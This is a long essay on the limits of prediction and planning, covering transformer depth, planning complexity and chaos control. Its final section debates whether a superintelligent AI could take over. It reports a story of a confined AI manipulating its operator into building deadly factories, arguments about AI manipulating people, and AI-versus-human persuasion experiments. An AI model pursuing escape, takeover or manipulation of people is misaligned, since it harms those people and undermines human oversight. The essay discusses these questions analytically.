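| 4 | under 75% | under 25% | 10 |

The accuracy figures are for networks with four layers. The last column comes from a version in which Burtsev trained networks of different depths to predict all four rows together. Even when he supplied the rule, accuracy three and four steps ahead was still only about 75 per cent, so finding the rule was not the main difficulty. In *Beyond Memorization*, adding layers helped a great deal, up to about six layers, but making them wider hardly helped.

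A four-layer network predicted up to four steps ahead almost perfectly once researchers trained it to write out the rows in between. Language models from 2025 showed a similar pattern on a version of the task in which friends raise their hands. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted one round ahead with about 72 per cent accuracy and four rounds ahead with 69 per cent. The drop was presumably small because the model could work through the rounds in writing. With 20 friends and a more complicated rule, no model reached 10 per cent.

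Wolfram tested a longer prediction. He trained a 59-layer network on 32 million examples of one automaton, then gave it 64 steps and had it predict the next 64 at once. It predicted the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly. Another network, which he trained on three bodies moving under gravity, also did well only on simple paths. He takes this as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible.

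A trained network's failure is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. Springer and Kenyon already had weights that performed a task perfectly, but their small networks failed to learn it when trained. Training can therefore miss a solution that the network is able to represent. A failed emulator, like Zenil and colleagues' failed extrapolations, shows only that one search method did not find a shortcut.

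### Why depth matters

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with long jumps. A transformer can do many computations in parallel within a layer, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input's length, so one pass through the network contains only a fixed number of successive steps.

Theorists express this with TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's size. The circuits can include gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer in a single pass inside this class.

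A circuit with a few layers of gates can predict Rule 90, and the number of layers stays the same however many steps ahead it predicts. It applies the digit shortcut to all the starting cells at once to find which ones affect the result, then checks whether an odd number of those are black. Predicting Rule 110, however, is P-complete. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most computer scientists believe, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can predict Rule 110 arbitrarily far ahead from every starting row in one pass.

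The theorem allows a deep network to predict some number of steps ahead in a single pass. Burtsev's networks needed about three more layers for each additional step, and at that rate a hundred layers would be enough for about 35 steps.

A transformer can get round the limit by writing out intermediate results, because it makes another pass for each word or symbol it writes and can read everything written so far. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps may grow as any fixed power of the input's length (as summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, 2026). With no limit on the number of steps, they can carry out any computation.

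In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine. At each step it outputs the machine's new state, the symbol the machine writes on the tape and the direction the head moves. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the head's current position, then retrieves the last symbol written there, which is the only other information required for the next step.

Written reasoning therefore compensates for a transformer's limited depth by reintroducing step-by-step simulation. A transformer that writes out every row of Rule 110 gets the right answer, but it uses far more computation than a ten-line program that simulates the same rule. Weather emulators similarly add depth when they feed each forecast back in as the next input.

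### The serial scaling hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) turn these results into a general claim about machine learning. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. They hypothesize that predicting cellular automata or the motion of many bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial, and that more parallel hardware alone will therefore not be enough to solve them.

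Like the limit on predicting Rule 110 in parallel, the hypothesis rests on an unproved assumption and concerns only worst cases. Rule 90 shows that it cannot hold for every cellular automaton. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical cases or give a good enough approximation. But they go too far when they write that predicting Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, since P-completeness does not rule out smaller speedups.

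A new theorem covers diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. If the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, then every problem the whole procedure can solve with high probability is also in TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps. The theorem assumes that the network is well trained and that the answer does not become more complex as the input grows. WeatherGen is a diffusion model, but it repeats the whole procedure for each step of the forecast, which does add depth.

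The experiments that Liu and colleagues cite are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it. In one, a network with eight narrow layers controlled a simulated humanoid body better than a network with four layers, each 16 times as wide.

### Actions that nobody has tried

An agent that plans with an emulator needs to predict the effects of its actions, possibly including some it has never taken. The training data may contain nothing comparable, and they can mislead even when they contain the action. For example, a network might be trained on records from a house where the heating comes on only in cold weather. Because the records link heating with low temperatures, the network may predict that turning the heating on in July will make the house cold. A simulation based on the flow of heat would predict that the house gets warmer.

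The automata suggest that an emulator can predict states it has never seen if it has learned all the local patterns that determine them. A row of 20 cells has about a million possible states, but under Burtsev's rules each new cell depends on one of only 32 local patterns. He calculated that about six and a half rows are usually enough to show every pattern, and his network's accuracy stopped improving after about eight. If a pattern is missing from the rows the network was trained on, it has to guess the cells that depend on that pattern.

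A trained network can sometimes guess well about cases it was never directly trained on. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes training transformers on Rule 30 and four other rules without grading their predictions for certain patterns. A wrong guess for one of these hidden patterns causes errors in later rows that are graded, and the paper argues that transformers can learn the rule's missing entries from this indirect evidence. This works only because the hidden patterns still occur in the training data and have visible consequences, so a network would have no such evidence about an action that nobody has ever taken.

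Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of a similar gap in real weather data in 2025. They trained versions of the emulator FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5), removing them either worldwide or from a single ocean basin. These versions forecast ordinary weather as well as one trained on the full data. The version that had seen no strong cyclones anywhere could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, and its good average scores did not reveal this failure. The version missing them from only one basin had some success forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

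AlphaFold has a comparable weakness. Someone who wants to alter a protein needs to know how the change will affect its stability. According to the guidance published with AlphaFold's database, nobody has validated the model for predicting the effects of mutations, and it is not expected to show a protein unfolding when a single mutation makes it unstable.

An agent can fill such gaps in the training data by trying new actions on a small scale and adding the results. This does not help if the effects appear only at full scale, or if the first attempt could do irreversible damage.

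## How much prediction an agent needs in order to plan and control

An agent can use an emulator or a simulation to predict where one plan would lead, but it has to compare many plans to find the best one. If it has ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that simulated a million plans per second would need about three million years to try them all. Adding one more step makes each simulation 5 per cent longer but multiplies the number of plans by ten.

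### Planning when the agent can see the state

The agent can avoid most of this work if many plans lead to the same few states. Suppose a warehouse robot is planning 20 moves and can be in 1,000 places, with ten possible moves in each. Whatever route it takes, after 19 moves it will be in one of those 1,000 places, so it only needs to find the best last move from each. It can then find the best move from each place with two moves left, then with three, and so on back to the start. This takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 comparisons. If moves sometimes go wrong, the robot has to average over the places where each move might leave it, which multiplies the work by at most 1,000.

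This method, dynamic programming, works for any Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that these problems are P-complete if the agent can always see the state. The computation therefore grows only polynomially with the number of states, but parallel computers probably can't make it very fast in general. They can when each action has only one possible result.

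Planning is difficult because the number of states can be enormous. A warehouse with 60 doors that can each be open or shut has 2⁶⁰ states, about a billion billion. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning with such yes-or-no facts is PSPACE-complete, even if the agent knows the starting state and the exact effect of every action. The shortest plan can also be very long. Moving a stack of 30 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes more than a billion moves.

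### Planning when part of the state is hidden

A doctor who does not know which illness a patient has must rely on test results, and the best next treatment may depend on all the earlier results. If a test with two possible results follows each treatment, a complete plan for 20 treatments has to cover 1,048,575 situations. With ten treatments to choose from, the number of such plans has more than a million digits. Instead of listing every plan, a program can go through the possible sequences of treatments and results one at a time, keeping only the current sequence in memory. This takes little memory but a very long time, because there are about 10²⁶ sequences.

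Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with a partly hidden state over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Their proof uses a game in which the agent and chance take turns setting variables to true or false. At the start, the system picks one condition from a list and hides it from the agent. At the end, it checks whether the settings satisfy that condition. Planning would be easy if the agent knew the condition. Without that knowledge, the agent can be certain of winning only if its choices will satisfy every condition on the list, whatever chance does. Deciding whether it can guarantee this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) proves that planning remains PSPACE-complete if the agent's goal also depends on what an observer will infer from its actions.

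The problem becomes undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no program can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Even if the system has only a few states, the agent's beliefs about them can take infinitely many values.

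Planners often give later rewards less weight, which makes the problem more manageable. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, everything after step 100 makes up less than 0.003 per cent of the total possible reward, so an agent can ignore those steps and still find a nearly optimal plan. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes even this version of the problem as undecidable, but that is true only of exact questions, such as whether any plan is worth more than a certain amount.

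Restricting the agent to plans with short descriptions also helps. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such plan over a limited number of steps belongs to a class between NP and PSPACE. This is probably easier than finding the best plan with a description of any length, but it is still hard.

### What sampling saves

As with quantum experiments, about 2,500 random simulations are enough to estimate a plan's chance of success to within about one percentage point, however many states the system has. If the agent tries 300 of the 10²⁰ plans at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is among the best 1 per cent.

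Whether a plan in the best 1 per cent is good enough depends on the problem. If the twenty steps are the digits of a combination lock, only one plan opens it, and nearly all of the best 1 per cent are useless. In 1999 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng described a more systematic method, which samples a few possible results of each action, then a few results of each action that could follow, and so on. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Programs that play Go reduce it further by using trained networks to choose which moves to explore.

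Some problems are hard even to approximate. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. A babysitter learns what a child is doing only by watching that child, and meanwhile the others may get into mischief. In the general version, called the restless bandit problem, determining whether the agent can earn any reward at all is PSPACE-hard. A fast method that always came within, say, 50 per cent of the best result would answer that question, so probably none exists.

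### Correcting a plan along the way

An agent can follow a plan fixed in advance, which is a list of actions, or a policy, which is a rule for choosing each action based on what the agent has observed so far. If the agent knows the starting state and the exact effect of every action, a fixed plan can be as good as a policy. Otherwise, a policy can do much better and may need less prediction.

Suppose a robot has to stop exactly ten metres away, and each attempt to move one metre succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The best fixed plan is to make eleven attempts, which leaves the robot in the right place only 38 per cent of the time. A robot that can read marks on the floor can keep trying until it reaches the tenth one, so it always stops in the right place without having to predict which attempts will fail.

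Statistical predictions can still be useful. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes an office robot that fetches coffee on request. It cannot know when the next request will come, but if requests are frequent, it can save time by waiting in the coffee room.

Around 1950, John von Neumann gave a lecture on the weather. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary, von Neumann hoped that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. In an unstable process, small errors grow, which makes the process hard to predict but also means that small pushes can have large effects.

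### Holding a chaotic system near an orbit

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to control a chaotic system by using its sensitivity to small changes. Such a system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, and it would repeat any one of them forever if it were exactly on it. These orbits are unstable, so even the smallest error soon drives the system away, but it keeps returning near each one. The method is to choose a useful orbit, wait until the system comes close to it, and then nudge the system slightly at each step to keep it there.

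They tested this on the Hénon map, a chaotic rule that replaces a number x with A − x² + 0.3y, where y is the previous value of x. With A = 1.4, the simplest orbit stays at x ≈ 0.884. Near it, errors grow by a factor of about 1.92 per step in one direction and shrink to about 16 per cent of their size per step in another. The controller changes A just enough to cancel the part of the error that would grow, and the rest shrinks without intervention. In the table, x starts 0.01 too high and the previous value was exactly right.

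| Step | Error in x if A stays at 1.4 | Error in x with control | Change to A for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | +0.0192 |
| 1 | −0.0178 | 0.0015 | −0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.0341 | 0.0002 | almost 0 |
| 3 | −0.0668 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |

If only smaller nudges are permitted, the system has to come closer to the orbit before the controller can hold it there. Ott and colleagues derived a formula in which nudges a tenth as large make the average wait about 15 times as long, and the wait from any particular starting state is unpredictable. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the orbit most of the time, but occasionally a large disturbance pushed it away and the controller had to wait for it to return.

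The method does not require the system's equations, because an experimenter can estimate the orbit and the growth of errors from past measurements. Later in 1990, physicists used the method to hold a real system near either of two orbits and switch between them at will. A controller does need a short forecast if the system changes too fast for the controller to measure and respond within one cycle. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) therefore calculate each nudge one or more cycles ahead.

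*Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* extends the original method to systems without friction, such as an ideal pinball game, where the original does not apply directly. Both versions need an orbit that suits the agent's purpose and some way to influence the system.

### The data-rate theorem

Control theorists have proved that such a controller needs at least log₂ k bits of information per step when the system is linear, meaning that the next error is a fixed multiple k of the present one plus the controller's correction. If errors grow fivefold at each step, as in the pinball calculation, the minimum is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per step.

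To see why, suppose the controller knows the error to within an interval one centimetre wide. Each step multiplies the error by five, so a step later the interval is five centimetres wide. If a measurement shows which fifth of the interval contains the error, the uncertainty returns to one centimetre, and the controller can push the system back towards the target. A two-bit measurement distinguishes only four parts, so the uncertainty grows by a quarter at every step. Three bits distinguish eight parts, which is more than enough. Seven bits for every three steps are just enough, because they distinguish 2⁷ = 128 parts and the error grows by a factor of 5³ = 125.

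Forecasting the same system 1,000 steps ahead requires about 2,322 bits at the start, or the roughly 700 decimal digits of the pinball example. The controller uses about as many bits in total, but it collects them along the way and never has to measure much more finely than a fifth of the permitted error. Each step magnifies differences that were previously too small to measure, so the same ordinary instrument can keep detecting them.

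If errors grow in several independent directions, the controller needs the sum of the bits required for each direction. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes that the minimum rate depends only on the product of the growth factors. Factors of 5 and 2 therefore require log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per step, while directions in which errors shrink require none. If the controller does not know the system's parameters exactly, the minimum rate also depends on how uncertain they are.

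According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same formula applies to nonlinear systems near an equilibrium point if there is no noise. For the Hénon map near its orbit, it gives log₂ 1.92, or slightly less than one bit per step. This local result does not cover keeping a nonlinear system stable from every possible starting state.

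Control is harder when the connection between the sensor and the controller is unreliable. Anant Sahai and Sanjoy Mitter showed in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that the average number of bits that get through does not by itself determine whether control is possible. Errors keep growing while the controller waits for a correct message, so the chance that the controller still has an earlier measurement wrong must fall quickly with time.

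The theorem gives the least information a controller needs, but the controller must also be able to push the system strongly enough. Meteorologists receive far more than a few bits per second about the atmosphere, but they have no means of correcting all the errors that grow in it.

### When to stop calculating

Even with feedback, an agent has to decide how long to think before each action. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He later called this satisficing. An option is good enough if it meets an aspiration level, which can rise or fall depending on how easy good options are to find.

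For example, suppose 100 options have values spread evenly at random between 0 and 100, and an agent loses half a point for each one it examines. If it examines all of them, the best is worth about 99 on average, but it loses 50 points and nets about 49. If it takes the first option worth at least 90, it examines about ten on average, loses about 5 points, and gets an option worth about 95, so it nets about 90. An aspiration level of 90 is the best choice here because the expected gain from examining one more option then equals the half point lost by examining it.

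The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general version of this idea around 1990. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the loss caused by the delay. A computation that makes a forecast more accurate but cannot change the decision therefore has no value.

Suppose a driver can take a main road, which always takes 40 minutes, or a back road, which takes 30 minutes if it is clear and 60 if it is blocked. The back road has a 60 per cent chance of being clear, so it takes 42 minutes on average, and a driver who leaves at once should take the main road. If a traffic simulation could show for certain whether the back road was clear, the expected journey would fall to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34 minutes. This would save six minutes, so the simulation is worth running if it takes four. If it were right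 only 80 per cent of the time, it would save 3.2 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to run, so the driver should leave without it.

Working out the exact value of a computation can take longer than the computation itself, and deciding whether to work it out raises the same question. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress by using quick estimates, for instance by assuming that the agent will act immediately after one more computation. This assumption can make an agent stop too early, because two computations that are useful only together each appear worthless on their own.

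### Judging acts by their consequences

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, so someone who tries to follow it literally faces all these planning problems. Stenseke compares the task to choosing the best salad from a bar with 30 ingredients. Two good ingredients can taste terrible together, so one has to consider every combination. There are about a billion, and checking one per second would take 34 years. Unlike the order of ingredients, the order of acts often matters. When it does, four possible acts give 64 plans, and twenty give more than six billion billion.

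Predicting the consequences of a single act can also be hard. If events depend on one another in a network of causes, calculating the probability of one event is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. The calculation is easy when the causes form a simple chain, but reducing a network to a chain leaves out connections and may give the wrong answer.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is plausible for a machine that must find the best act in every conceivable situation, although most of the hardness results rest on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. One result that needs no such assumption is that planning for teams whose members each see only part of the situation takes exponential time in the worst case. But these results do not show that ordinary moral choices are hard. For example, someone who finds a wallet with the owner's address in it has only a few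 serious options.

Many consequentialists reply that their theory is a standard for judging acts, not a method for choosing them. Stenseke notes that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick all took this view. An act can be the best even if nobody can work that out, just as a route can be the shortest even if nobody can find it. Stenseke asks what use a moral theory is if it cannot guide decisions. One answer is that people can use the standard to compare the available methods and adopt whichever tends to lead to the best results.

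Those methods often include rules. A driver who stops at a red light relies on the fact that the rule does more good than harm, instead of calculating the consequences of stopping. Stenseke cites a 2020 analysis by Felix Lindner and colleagues, who found that checking whether a plan contains any forbidden act takes time proportional to the plan's length. But they found that checking whether it satisfies utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, is PSPACE-complete. Rules that mention consequences save less work, because checking principles about avoiding harm is about as hard as solving NP-complete problems.

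Stenseke argues that using rules still takes work. Somebody has to find a good rule by reasoning or experience, and an agent has to recognise the situations in which it applies. A rule can also survive because everyone expects everyone else to follow it, even when another rule would be better for all.

Agents can also estimate consequences instead of calculating them fully, but the distant future is especially hard to estimate. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that most of an act's consequences are impossible to foresee, so consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, cycling to work instead of driving may change which cities hurricanes strike decades later. A common reply is that nobody has any reason to expect worse hurricanes from cycling than from driving, so these effects cancel out in a comparison of expected consequences.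 The reply is weaker for acts such as building a dam, where we have specific reasons to expect large long-term effects, both good and bad, but no reliable way to weigh them.

A consequentialist can use Russell and Wefald's approach to decide when to rely on a rule and when to calculate. An ambulance driver should usually follow the standard procedure at a junction, because a delay of even a few seconds is likely to do more harm than the extra thought would prevent. A health ministry planning vaccinations for the following year has time to run simulations for months, and should do so if the results might change its plan enough to justify the effort.

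## Whether the limits would hold back a far more intelligent planner

Some researchers argue that even a planner far more intelligent than any person would have little advantage wherever success depends on events nobody can foresee. Others reply that such a planner would seldom need to foresee them.

### Skills with a low ceiling

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask how much better than people any mind could become. They define a superintelligence as a mind with unlimited cognitive ability, memory and computing power that must still obey the laws of physics, so any limit on it also applies to every weaker mind.

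How much a more intelligent planner could outperform people depends on the task. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine could play it better. Chess leaves more room for improvement, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. People are also far from perfect at pinball, but no player can plan many bounces ahead because the ball's path is chaotic. AI Impacts, which published Heninger and Johnson's work, notes that a machine could still win through faster reactions or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table.

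Heninger and Johnson conclude that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in predicting chaotic systems. They accept that a superintelligence could predict averages and probabilities, and might find patterns that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems the probabilities themselves change unpredictably. Others can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on tiny differences in their starting conditions, so a forecaster may not know which set of probabilities applies.

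### Plans that run through people's reactions

AI Impacts applies this argument to a story about an AI that its makers have confined to a computer. The AI says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call such a plan ridiculous because some step would depend on a chaotic process. They know the story only by word of mouth, and say that few people's worries about AI depend on it.

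A plan that depends on a long chain of human reactions would be fragile even without chaos. If 20 people have to react as predicted, and each prediction has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has a 12 per cent chance of working. With 99 per cent accuracy, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human reactions too unpredictable for any planner to reach that accuracy.

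If even the most detailed copy of a chaotic brain soon behaves differently from the original, an AI could not find the most effective message by testing thousands of them on a copy of its listener. It might have to rely on rules of thumb, like those people use to imagine themselves in someone else's position. AI Impacts compares this with weather forecasting, where historical averages are more accurate than a detailed simulation for forecasts far enough ahead. It infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear.

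Heninger and Johnson add several caveats. Much human behaviour is clearly predictable, perhaps because the relevant parts of the brain are not chaotic or because their average behaviour is stable. Nobody knows how strongly chaos in single nerve cells affects a person's decisions. Heninger and Johnson also had not checked how effectively people can brainwash each other, which they consider an obvious test of their claim. Engineers can sometimes remove or control chaos, so not all chaotic systems are truly unpredictable.

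Manipulating a person also requires less precise prediction than the comparison with a copied brain implies. A persuader needs to predict whether the listener will agree, but does not need to predict which nerve cells will fire, just as someone boiling water does not need to know where the first bubble will form.

### Whether intelligence pays less over longer time spans

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a related argument about strategy in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that it would have a comparable advantage in running a company or a country.

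Barak and Edelman distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. Increasing a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. To take control from humanity, an AI with long-term goals would have to beat people who have powerful AI tools for short-term goals. Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between a company run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

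Barak and Edelman argue that better reasoning helps most with forecasts over intermediate time spans. Simple rules are often enough for the near future. Further ahead, sophisticated models do much better than simple ones, but eventually every model's forecast becomes no better than a simple baseline, such as the long-term average. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to avoid questions that are as regular as clocks or as unpredictable as clouds. They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

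Their other main argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful sequences of actions. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 35 per cent of ten-step attempts reach the reward, but only 0.5 per cent of fifty-step attempts do, which leaves the system very few successes to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company cannot repeat last year with a different strategy.

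AI Impacts objects that the measure should include how chaotic or complex the system is, not just time, as the contrast between eclipses and pinball shows. It adds that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can take great skill. Chaos reduces the benefit of each increase in intelligence, but a planner may still need a lot of intelligence to reach the best possible performance. AI Impacts therefore thinks that people with narrow AI tools probably could not compete with a superintelligence.

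### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their argument with cognitive scores from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), a study of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980. Nearly all the men had taken the army's entrance tests at 18 or 19. The scores run from 1 to 9, with 5 for the middle 20 per cent and 9 for the top 4 per cent.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Time span of decisions, according to Barak and Edelman |
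|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | Shorter |
| Economists | 7.0 | Shorter |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | Shorter |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | Shorter |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | Longer |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | Longer |
| Mayors | 6.2 | Longer |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | Longer |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | Longer |

If intelligence were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the Swedish leaders would then have scored 9, the top score, which was clearly not the case. The largest companies also paid their chief executives about three times what doctors earned, so they could presumably have attracted more top scorers if they had wanted them.

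But the scores reflect who gets a job and don't measure how much intelligence helps them do it. Medical schools select students largely by their school results, while a company may accept a lower score from a charismatic candidate. AI Impacts suggests that such a trade-off would explain the Swedish data equally well. Dal Bó and colleagues also have leadership scores, which army psychologists based on interviews. Economists and political scientists were among the lowest on this measure, below politicians and chief executives. An AI might not face this trade-off between intelligence and leadership ability.

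Among the leaders themselves, however, chief executives of larger companies scored higher than those of smaller ones, and members of parliament scored higher than mayors, who scored higher than ordinary councillors. Barak and Edelman count a decision as longer-term if it involves more people, so by their definition the leaders with the longest-term jobs tended to score highest. The gap between chief executives of the largest and smallest companies is 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 points between those at the largest companies and doctors. This pattern may only reflect stronger competition for the best-paid jobs, but it does not support the claim that intelligence matters less over longer spans.

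The division of occupations is also debatable. One reader of the essay pointed out that scientists often pursue very long-term goals. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. The average scores of these occupations also differ by less than one standard deviation, so the comparison is weak evidence about a planner far more intelligent than any person.

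### Choosing plans that need no forecast

In the online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post *The Power of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a capable planner would choose plans that do not rely on predicting what is unpredictable. For example, nobody can forecast the weather three months before a wedding, but the couple can hire a tent.

A planner can also correct its mistakes. Suppose that each of the 20 steps in the earlier plan still has a 90 per cent chance of working, but the planner can notice a failure and try once more, with the same chance of success. Each step then works 99 per cent of the time, so the whole plan has an 82 per cent chance of success without better predictions. This kind of feedback control is less useful in a conflict, where a failed first attempt may warn the opponent.

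Some commenters argued that chaos even helps a planner, because small pushes can have large effects. Others replied that a planner has to keep intervening, and that opponents who react faster can cancel its pushes. People can also make themselves harder to steer by choosing at random.

Byrnes also argued that the limits of a superintelligence are not evidence that it would be only slightly better than people. He imagined an AI that could do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do together, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. This AI could not predict a pinball's path much further ahead than a person could, but it could accomplish far more than humanity can today.

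Chaos also limits human planners, but it did not stop them from reaching the moon. Someone arguing that a superintelligence would gain little would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world, or that every remaining opportunity depends on a chaotic process. Heninger and Johnson claim neither, and they agree that performance well above human skill is possible in many tasks.

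A planner can also be sure of the result without knowing the path to it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Chess is a favourable case, however, because Stockfish has the exact rules and the position of every piece, while a general or a chief executive has to plan with incomplete knowledge of both the rules and the situation.

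### AI persuaders against human experts

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that an AI could use superior intelligence to manipulate people, and compared it to persuading a dog to give up a bone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested AI persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 participants. They reported the results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

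In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average and the AI systems by about 13. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

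The AI's advantage came from how much information it could provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted the change in opinion, whether or not the claims were accurate.

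These results are evidence against the idea that persuasion can't exceed the level of human experts. They do not contradict Heninger and Johnson's claim about simulating brains, because the AI did not need to simulate anyone. They also do little to weaken Barak and Edelman's main argument, because changing an opinion in a 14-minute chat is a short-term goal by their definition, and people could use such an AI as a tool.

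The advantage can make a plan much more reliable if the plan relies on averages, but a plan that needs a long chain of particular reactions remains fragile. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with at most 34 per cent for any group of human persuaders. Suppose these rates applied to a real campaign and people responded independently. If the campaign had to convert five particular opponents, it would succeed only about 2.5 per cent of the time with the AI and 0.5 per cent with the humans. If it had to convert at least 40 out of 100 opponents, it would succeed about 95 per cent of the time with the AI and about 12 per cent with the humans.

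The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A planner who wanted opinions to stay changed for years would probably have to keep talking to people, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would work.

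### Longer tasks and forecasting contests

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and by 2026 the best systems could complete tasks that take people many hours. This progress weakens Barak and Edelman's argument that long sequences of actions are too hard to learn, at least for the kinds of task METR uses.

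But the length of the tasks an AI can complete does not measure how far ahead it can predict. Many of METR's tasks involve software, where a system can run a program, read the error message and try again. It can work for hours without having to predict much beyond the next test. Guessing a share price a year from now takes only a moment, but the guess may be unreliable however much work goes into it. An AI could therefore become able to complete tasks twice as long without being able to forecast the weather a day further ahead.

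Forecasting contests measure prediction more directly. In ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best human forecasters were still more accurate than the best language models in October 2025, although the gap was narrowing. Barak and Edelman expect AI to do well over intermediate time spans, so an overall win for AI would not settle the dispute with them. A better test would compare AI, people and simple baselines on questions about next week, next year and the next decade. Their view would gain support if AI's advantage disappeared on the questions about the next decade.

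### How much of a conflict is unpredictable

The two sides disagree partly about how much the outcome of a war or a business rivalry depends on chaotic processes. Barak and Edelman think that long time spans and the interactions of many people make elaborate strategies unreliable. AI Impacts adds that markets may be hard to predict because traders look for patterns and act on them, which can make the patterns disappear. The other side can point to the parts of a conflict that people can test in advance, such as weapons, software and supply lines.

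One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage. But it also has to recognise that strategy beforehand, which it cannot do if the results of every candidate are equally unpredictable.

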